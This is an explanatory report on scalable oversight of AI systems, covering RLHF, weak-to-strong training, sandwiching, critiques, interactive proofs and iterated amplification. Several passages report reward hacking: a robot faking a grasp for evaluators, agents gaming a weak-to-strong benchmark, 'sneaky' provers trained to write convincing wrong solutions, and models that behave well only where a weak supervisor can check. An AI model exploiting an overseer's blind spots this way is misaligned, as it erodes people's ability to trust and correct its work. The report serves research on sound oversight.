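# Expert-novice oversight and peer checking of AI systems

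## What are the two ways of modelling oversight?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces and acting on the result. The overseer is the person or model that does the checking. Developers use the overseer's verdict to decide whether to accept a piece of work. They also use it to train the system, and a verdict used this way affects much of the system's later work.

Two models of oversight come from ordinary human institutions. In the first, a more capable party examines a less capable one, as a teacher marks an essay. In the second, parties of about equal ability examine each other, as scientists do in peer review. The first model fits AI well as long as people know the task better than the machine does. Once the machine is better at the task, the weaker party has to examine the stronger one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system that writes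 a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. People who do not understand the science can hardly tell the system how to improve the report. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scores higher. The score is often hard to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons instead of a formula.

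OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on joint work with DeepMind, describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward function to those choices, trained the robot on it, and then showed the person new pairs where it was most uncertain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, while the robot went through some 70 hours of simulated practice. Nobody watched most of that practice, so each choice, right or wrong, influenced far more behaviour than the person had seen.

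*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same cycle to a language model that summarised Reddit posts. Human evaluators picked the better summary, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then tuned the summariser to score well with the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual mathematics. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the hidden quality of a response. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is then

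P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Responses of equal quality each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The last stage adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses get a high r, usually with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

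Human comparisons are expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a model make them instead. In *Constitutional AI*, from the AI developer Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model two responses to a harmful prompt and asked which was better under one of only about ten written principles. The model's choices trained the reward model on harmlessness, while human choices still trained it on helpfulness. Other set-ups have no reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each solution to a mathematics problem and vote on it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

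Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers still help to improve its models by choosing between responses. In mathematics and coding, a program can sometimes check the answer and supply the reward without an overseer. But as Liu and colleagues note, this works only where something outside the model can verify the output, and even there the check usually measures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

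RLHF and RLAIF have no step that compares the evaluator's verdict with the truth. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators mistook this for a real grasp, so the robot learned to do it. The researchers fixed this case by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth. Bai and colleagues report a similar problem with an earlier Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation.

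The harm done by wrong verdicts depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors weaken the signal, but they largely cancel over thousands of comparisons. A systematic error recurs in the same kind of case, so asking the overseer again does not remove it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, which is noisy but has little bias, with AI feedback, which is consistent but biased, so that a flawed AI labeller passes on its flaws efficiently. This contrast may be too simple, since the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers was a human bias that training also passed on efficiently.

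Optimisation makes an overseer's systematic errors worse because training reinforces responses that score highly, whether they are good or the overseer overrates them. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons used to build it and still fail in use, because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent among those comparisons. The result is reward hacking, in which the system learns to get high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Wrong approvals matter more here than wrong rejections because, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal observe in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, approving a bad answer trains the model towards bad work, while rejecting a good one mostly withholds a reward.

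### Who solves, who checks and who decides

A human labeller in RLHF both looks for faults and gives the verdict. It helps to separate these jobs, as Kenton and colleagues do with a generator that solves the task, a critic that examines the solution, and a judge that decides. In this report, "judge" means the overseer who gives the final verdict after reading what one or more models have argued. A judge may be unable to solve the task, or to find the faults in a solution without help.

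Suppose a software company wants to change 5,000 lines of the program that pays refunds to customers. The change contains a fault that makes the program pay twice if a customer presses the refund button twice in quick succession.

Suppose a junior engineer writes a code change that contains a fault, and a senior engineer reviews it. The senior has seen this kind of fault before, finds it by reading the code, and explains how to fix it. The junior's covering note makes little difference. This is expert-novice oversight, in which one side is clearly more capable at the task. Here the expert is the overseer, so the capability gap (the difference in task performance between the overseer and whoever they check) is in the overseer's favour.

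When the senior writes the change and the junior reviews it, the oversight is still expert-novice, but the novice is the one checking. The junior can confirm that the tests pass and that the senior's explanation is coherent, but neither check will reveal the double payment unless a test happens to cover it. If the senior's pay depends on the junior's approval, the senior can earn as much with a persuasive explanation as with correct code. Elasky and colleagues describe the same incentive as paying an expert for how good an answer looks to a non-expert. They expect the gap between how good an answer looks and how good it is to widen as the task grows and the non-expert runs short of time and attention. A person who supervises a model that programs better than they do is in the junior's position.

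The senior may also be allowed to argue for the change. When a single model argues for an answer before a judge, with no opponent, researchers call the protocol consultancy. Experimenters use it as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, but they set it up in different ways. In the experiments reported in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant had a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer, while in those of Elasky and colleagues it defended the answer it had produced itself. Results from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

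In the remaining arrangement, two senior engineers each write a version of the change and review the other's. This is peer checking, in which parties of about equal capability examine one another's work. Either engineer can find the double payment in the other's code and has a motive to report it. But they cannot agree on which version to use, so the decision still falls to a novice, a manager who cannot read code. Debate has this structure, with two models of similar capability arguing against each other before a novice judge. Peer prediction tries to do without the judge by scoring the peers' reports against one another. Amplification keeps the weak overseer but adds AI assistants that answer parts of the question.

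The second engineer does help the manager, because a good objection can narrow the question to one a novice can answer. A manager who can't read code has no way to assess 5,000 lines of it, but can still press a button twice in a test copy of the program and count the payments. Some disputes can't be narrowed this way. For example, if the engineers disagree about whether the design will be hard to maintain in five years, the manager is left with two confident experts who contradict each other.

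### Goldman's novice and two experts

Plato raised the manager's problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguished two versions of the problem. An expert assessing another expert can use her own opinions about the subject. A novice has no such opinions, or doesn't trust them enough to use them to settle a dispute between experts, and must choose without first becoming an expert. Goldman asked whether the novice could still have good reason to believe one expert over another, and considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

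A judge in a debate has to rely mostly on arguments, and Goldman is cautious about them. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so the novice can seldom verify the premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the novice may infer that the first knows more, without knowing whether any particular rebuttal was correct. Goldman accepts this advantage in rebuttal as an inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that it is easy to confuse with the speed and polish of any practised debater. It can also take expertise to tell whether a reply answered the objection.

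Counting the experts on each side requires no knowledge of the subject, but interpreting the count may. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it. By Bayes' rule, a novice who learns that both believe H should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H), H) / P(Y(H) | X(H), not-H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket equal 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman points out that Y can also add nothing without always following X. If Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, the second bracket is still 1 as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence when Y is more likely to agree if X is right. For example, if Y agrees in 90% of the cases where X is right and 45% of those where X is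 wrong, the agreement doubles the odds.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions. He says the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and the examples are unconvincing. The algebra is sound if expert Y is as likely to follow expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, but it is much less clear whether a novice can know that two given experts are related in this way. Two copies of one AI model are an obvious case for suspicion, because they may well share their mistakes.

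Credentials raise a similar problem because they record the approval of other experts, and the novice needs some reason to trust those experts too.

An expert's interests are easier to check, because a novice can find out who pays the expert without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Evidence about interests helps only where the rivals' interests differ, so it is of little use to the judge of a debate in which training rewards both models for winning.

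Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence about which expert to trust, because a statement that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. A novice who sees an expert proved right on many such questions has reason to trust that expert on others, and some reason to trust the people the expert has trained. The manager could likewise log which engineer's past warnings ended in real failures. This takes no programming skill, but it does take time and a supply of cases in which the truth comes out. Goldman concedes that a juror with two rival witnesses has neither.

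### How reliance on the weaker party can worsen

The weaker party is the participant least capable at the task. In the example, this is the junior or the manager, and in the oversight of advanced AI it is usually the human or a smaller model. An arrangement that can safely rely on this party today may become unsafe later, for any of three reasons.

The system may improve while the overseer's ability stays the same. The capability gap then widens, and more of the system's work is beyond the overseer's ability to check. This can happen even if the system does not try to deceive the overseer.

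Training may teach the system to exploit the weaker overseer's errors. Each round rewards outputs that the overseer wrongly approves, so the system produces more of them. The overseer's verdicts become less accurate even though the overseer has not changed.

The weaker party may also lose skill. People who leave the work, or the search for faults in it, to a machine get less practice and are less able to do the next review. The gap between them and the system then widens even if the system never improves.

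## Can a weaker overseer judge a stronger system directly?

Most people who check an AI system's work read one answer from one model and decide whether to accept it, with no second model to point out the faults. Some researchers measure how well this works by asking people to judge a model's answers and comparing their judgments with those of experts. Others replace the person with a small model, train a larger model on its judgments, and measure what the larger model learns.

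### Sandwiching

An experiment on weak oversight needs someone who knows the right answers and can check the overseer's judgments. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that researchers now call sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get correct answers with help from the model but not from the experts, and the experimenter then scores their answers against the experts' answers.

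Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022. Participants chatted with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some were factual questions from a collection called MMLU, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People working with the model scored higher than either people or the model alone, and Bowman's group credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

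In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped on the factual questions. The human took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and people who asked the model nothing were the most accurate. Hard questions may simply lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm. But it fits a simpler strategy than cross-examination, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's.

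Suppose a person using that strategy knows 40% of the answers and would score 55% alone by guessing among four options on the rest. The model is right 65% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person can't answer. If the person accepts the model's answers on those questions, together they score 40% + 0.65 × 60% = 79%, although the person catches none of the model's errors there. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing and will accept every remaining error. This explanation doesn't cover the story questions, where participants had little knowledge of their own to use and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

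### Why people accept a model's errors

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions. They answered 69% correctly, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's own score.

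In the main experiment, reviewers had more time and better sources. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

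The group without the research questions got 74% right and the group with them got 73%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so a participant who accepted every answer without reading it would have done at least as well as the average reviewer. That participant would have been useless as an overseer, because accepting every answer gives no information about which ones are wrong. Accuracy over all questions obscures this problem, and becomes more misleading as the model improves.

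The online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Their written explanations suggest why it did not expose the errors. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing they could recognise as a contradiction, and counted this in the model's favour. One participant, struggling with a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

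Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of it may be sound reasoning. A reviewer who knows that the model is right three times in four starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is right. Suppose a search finds no contradiction in 95% of the cases where the model is right and in 85% of those where it is wrong. An empty search should raise the odds to 3 × 0.95 / 0.85, or about 3.4 to 1. The reviewer is right to become slightly more confident, but this applies equally to wrong answers whose errors the search missed. Better reasoning won't fix this unless the reviewer also gets better at finding errors.

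Experts examined the model's own research questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions the model had marked as high priority, only 55% were. The study tested simple protocols with lay reviewers and a 2023 model, and Recchia and colleagues don't claim that it counts against more elaborate methods. It does set a minimum standard, which is that a method of oversight should do better than accepting everything the model says.

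### Training a strong model on weak labels

An overseer who can't correct a model's individual answers might still be good enough to train it. The model may learn what the overseer was trying to reward and do better than the overseer's own verdicts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weaker model as the overseer of a stronger one.

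They took a small model and trained it on correct answers to a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled a fresh set of examples and made mistakes in doing so. Next they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

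PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the larger model reaches a ceiling of 90% when trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. PGR is relative, so it doesn't show how many errors remain. A student that reaches 89% with a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling of 90% also scores 0.5.

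Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, and almost nothing when it was very small. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This result matters most for current training methods because reward models perform the same task in RLHF.

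A student can outperform its teacher because it doesn't learn the task from scratch. A large language model can already tell praise from complaint, so the labels only have to show it which distinction to make. If the teacher mislabels one review in five at random, no simple rule reproduces the mistakes, so the easiest pattern to learn is the correct one. If the teacher instead marks every sarcastic review as positive, a student that recognises sarcasm can learn to make the same mistake every time. Systematic errors are therefore much more dangerous than random ones, as they are in RLHF.

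The amount of training matters too. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds. The student's gain depends on the teacher's accuracy on new cases and on its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Excessive training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

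Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term reduces the teacher's influence, so it helps only when the student's predictions are better than the teacher's.

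Training a system to surpass its overseer may be harder when the overseer is a human than when it is a small model. A future system will probably have a detailed model of human judgment, so it could easily learn to predict what a person would approve of instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues also note that their student models had been trained on human-level work during pretraining, while no such examples may exist for tasks beyond human ability. Both differences could make their results too optimistic.

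### Results from 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to look for better training methods. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and the task was again to predict preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

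Unlike a real overseer, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned the PGR. Their search for a method therefore relied on perfect labels, even though the teacher's were weak. Some agents also tried to get round the problem. On a mathematics task, for instance, one ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

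The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original search, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at full scale.

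The production trial also shows that these methods depend on the strong model's own leanings. The method that Wen and colleagues transferred estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning. It failed on the production data because those leanings were too weak to correct the labels. Such a method relies less on the weaker party by trusting the system being trained. That is reasonable if the problem is to bring out knowledge the system already has, but it gives no protection against a system whose own view is mistaken or dishonest.

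### Asking for critiques instead of labels

Another option is to give the weak overseer an easier job. A reader who can't tell whether a proof is correct may still notice that it skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic didn't have to solve the problem or give a verdict.

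The strong model solved about 72% of 60 competition mathematics problems on its first attempt. After criticism from a model that solved only 40% itself, it solved 75%, a gain of two problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. When the strong model had sixteen attempts and any correct one counted, the critiques raised its GPQA Diamond score from 83.8% to 90.4%, but the gain in mathematics was still only two problems. This scoring does not test whether an overseer can recognise which attempt is correct.

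Some of the benefit may come from revision itself. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the strong model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks within sixteen attempts without revision and on 90.8% with the weak model's critiques. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score was still 88.0%. They did not test revision without any critique, so it is hard to say how much the critic contributed. On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critiques clearly mattered, because the same kind of harmful critique lowered the score to 83.3%, slightly below the 83.8% that the model achieved without revision.

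Jin and colleagues then used the critiques for training. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and a second check found the critique relevant, and trained the strong model to give, without critiques, the answers it would have given with them. Average accuracy on the instruction tasks rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On the science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Filtering the critiques still required knowing the correct answer, even though writing them no longer did. The hardest part of the overseer's job would therefore remain for tasks on which nobody can tell whether the revised answer is correct.

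### Making answers easier to check

Developers can also change the stronger model, training it to write answers that a weaker one can check. Prover-verifier games aim to do this by having a capable prover present a solution and a less capable verifier decide whether to believe it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kirchner and colleagues used such a game in 2024 to train for legibility, meaning reasoning that people or smaller models can check accurately. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong but convincing solutions, so the verifier had to learn to resist persuasion. People working under time pressure also found the resulting solutions easier to check.

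An overseer can reach a correct verdict without finding the fault. Recchia and colleagues' dataset includes arguments that rightly call a computer program faulty but misidentify the fault. An overseer who rejects bad work for the wrong reasons may score well on a test but fail on harder problems, where superficial signs no longer coincide with real errors.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) removes persuasion from the reviewer's decision. It borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The reviewer may ask the model anything, but only passed checks count towards acceptance, and each check must have a known maximum chance of passing a false claim.

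Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements that the schedule must meet, for example that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. She then picks one at random and compares the schedule with the original records. If the schedule breaks even one requirement, this check has at least a 1% chance of finding it, however persuasive the model is. The chance of a false pass, q, is therefore at most 0.99. The organiser may also make mistakes. If she carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

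q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991. The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. To limit the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, she accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, so on average a check does not raise its score. Because the score also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

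The organiser would need 332 passed checks to get this guarantee, but Zhang and colleagues assume she has time for 20. More checks also give the reviewer more chances to fail a true claim by mistake. If each check is 90% reliable, 332 checks leave practically no guarantee that she will accept a correct schedule.

Other tasks suit the method much better. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, wherever the error is, so five independent tests miss it at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person could do better with five such tests than by multiplying the matrices in full, given the same total effort. They assumed the figures for human reliability and have not tested the method on people.

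They ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without any revision 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gave, and 101 of the 151 right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance was no longer evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, still accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones on the harder set. Free questioning seems to work while the verifier understands the subject well enough to ask about the right things, but a verifier has no obvious way to notice when it no longer does.

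### What a novice can catch alone

A weaker overseer can catch errors that show up in comparisons they know how to make, such as a citation that doesn't match its source, two statements that contradict each other, or a program that fails a test. They can also catch mistakes in the parts of a task they understand, and can estimate how often errors occur if they have a complete list of things to check and enough time to sample from it. In training, their random mistakes are tolerable because a strong student tends not to copy them.

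Weaker overseers are unlikely to catch an error that takes expertise to recognise, such as a legal exception they have never heard of, because a search that finds no error looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. They are also likely to miss a single fault in a large piece of work, unless it affects many of the possible checks. They cannot correct a mistake that they consistently make too. A strong system may also learn where these limits lie. Jin and colleagues cite work by Yang and others (2025) in which strong models behaved well on questions within the weak supervisor's knowledge and remained misaligned on questions outside it.

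The double payment in the refund program is hard for the junior engineer to catch for a related reason. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, because no finite list of requirements covers them. The junior could expose this fault in a minute by pressing the refund button twice, but someone has to think of trying that first.

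## Can assistance keep the overseer ahead of the system?

The junior engineer reviewing the refund program could ask AI assistants where the program sends money, what each part of it records, and what happens when a customer presses a button twice. With good enough answers, she might review the change as well as a senior engineer would. This is the idea behind amplification. If the assistants improve as fast as the system under review, an overseer who uses them can stay more capable than the system.

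### The informed oversight problem

An overseer can be more capable than a system and still misjudge its work. Paul Christiano, who worked on amplification at OpenAI, called this the informed oversight problem. Suppose a model is meant to paint original pictures but copies an obscure painting from its training data. An overseer who has never seen that painting will think the copy is original, even if she knows far more about art than the model does. She could catch the copying if the model had to look up the painting in an archive and she could read the archive's records. But if the model has memorised the painting, the only trace is in its numerical parameters, which nobody can easily interpret.

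Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a formal version. A system produces an output y with real value U(y), and the overseer gives it a reward B(y). Write e(y) for the overseer's error, so that

B(y) = U(y) + e(y).

The system's reward is the true value of its output plus any error in the overseer's rating, so it gains by raising either one. If it can't predict the errors, it expects the same error for every output, and its best strategy is to do good work. If it can predict them, it may gain more from outputs that the overseer overrates. For example, an original painting worth 6 might receive a reward of 6, while a worthless copy receives 8. Reward hacking can also produce such outputs without the system planning it. The overseer therefore needs to know what the system knows about each output, and general ability doesn't guarantee that.

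The overseer could get that knowledge by using copies of the system as assistants. She can ask a copy whether the picture resembles an existing painting. The copy has learned from the same data as the system, but it may fail to recall the painting when asked, or it may not answer honestly. If she can't check its answers, she will also find it hard to train it to be honest.

### How iterated amplification works

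In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. They intended it for tasks too large for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A human, H, splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design would serve more people, what each would cost, and what could go wrong. Copies of the current model, X, answer these, and H combines the answers into a verdict. H also makes value judgments, such as how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth.

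Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the researchers record every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions from these records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the same final answers directly, without asking subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H works alone and can answer only simple questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X can handle, X learns to answer the harder ones directly, and the cycle repeats. If every question splits into five, after four rounds of splitting X is imitating the result of a tree with 625 questions at the bottom, although training never runs the whole tree at once.

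*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to a model M, and describes a method that repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The overview also considers having Amp(M) inspect M whenever M changes, so that the assisted human oversees M as well as teaching it.

The method works only if, in each round, H working with several copies of X answers better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argue that even a team that does 10% better than a single copy provides a useful training signal. But X imitates the team imperfectly, so the gain from teamwork must exceed what X loses in copying. Suppose X answers 80% of questions correctly, the team answers 84%, and the retrained X answers 83%. The next round starts from a better model. If the team had reached only 81%, the same one-point loss would have left X at 80%.

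Nobody can directly measure whether this condition holds when the right answers are unknown. The human, H, is in the process because nothing else defines a good answer. The system, X, learns whatever standard H applies when combining the parts, including H's mistakes.

### Assistants that evaluate instead of answering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate another agent's work. Developers train the first agent, A₁, on ordinary human feedback. When they train a later agent, Aₖ, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user judge the results. For example, if the new agent writes novels, assistants trained on narrower tasks could summarise the plot or check that the characters stay consistent, and the user could score each novel from their reports instead of reading it in full.

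Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the new agent, X, copies the team's answers. With recursive reward modelling, the agent is trained to produce work that the assisted user scores highly. It can therefore find better work than the team could have written, but also work that the user and the assistants all overrate. The two methods overlap, since Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of iterated amplification to learn a reward function from the assisted human.

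*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to control autonomous systems, describes recursive reward modelling as a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgment. It concludes that the evidence is too limited to show whether, for agents in practical use, the method works better or worse than debate or rewarding individual reasoning steps.

### How errors add up

Suppose a reviewer divides the 5,000-line refund change into five parts, and divides each part into five again, until she has split it four times. She now has 625 pieces of eight lines each, and an assistant answers one question about each piece. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and her verdict is right only when every answer is right, she succeeds with probability

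0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

She can ask three assistants about each piece and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003. The whole review then requires 1,875 answers and succeeds about 83% of the time.

If all three assistants make the same systematic errors, as copies of one model may, voting leaves the chance of success at 0.2%. Even if the assistants share an error on only one question in a thousand, adding more votes cannot raise the chance of success above 0.999⁶²⁵, or about 54%.

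The reviewer can also make mistakes. The tree has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 points where someone splits a question and later combines the answers. If each of these steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the review succeeds 21% of the time with perfect answers at the bottom, and 17% of the time with the majority votes.

Many tasks can tolerate more errors than this. A few wrong entries don't ruin an estimate of a transit system's cost, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A person who combines answers may also notice that two of them conflict. The strict calculation fits proofs and security reviews better, since a single wrong step can make the conclusion false.

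### Experiments on algorithms and books

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems. In one, the model received a rule for rearranging up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after the rule was applied many times. A question about eight repetitions could be split into two easier ones: where the item goes after four, and where an item in that place goes after four more. A program split the questions and combined the answers instead of a human. When the program reached a question about a single repetition, it received the correct answer.

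The model learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. Ordinary training used tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, and about twice as much computation per question. So the model can build on its own earlier answers over many rounds without starting to produce nonsense. But the splits and the answers to the simplest subquestions were reliable, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

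In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries. They compared a summary only with the text the model had been given, so they didn't have to read the book. Each example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the whole book.

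For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%. Summaries written by people were much better on average, and the model's often read like a list of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained errors from all the levels below. Training on the first branch of the tree worked about as well as training on all of it, so the extra human feedback higher up brought no clear benefit in this experiment. Wu and colleagues did not settle on a reason.

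### Critiques of critiques

Another way to help an overseer is to add layers of judgment without splitting up the question. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the automated researchers) tested this. A critic reads two answers to a question and gives their own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques, then gives an answer. A third level adds another pair of critiques. The hope is that judging a critique is easier than writing one, because the critique already identifies the steps that matter.

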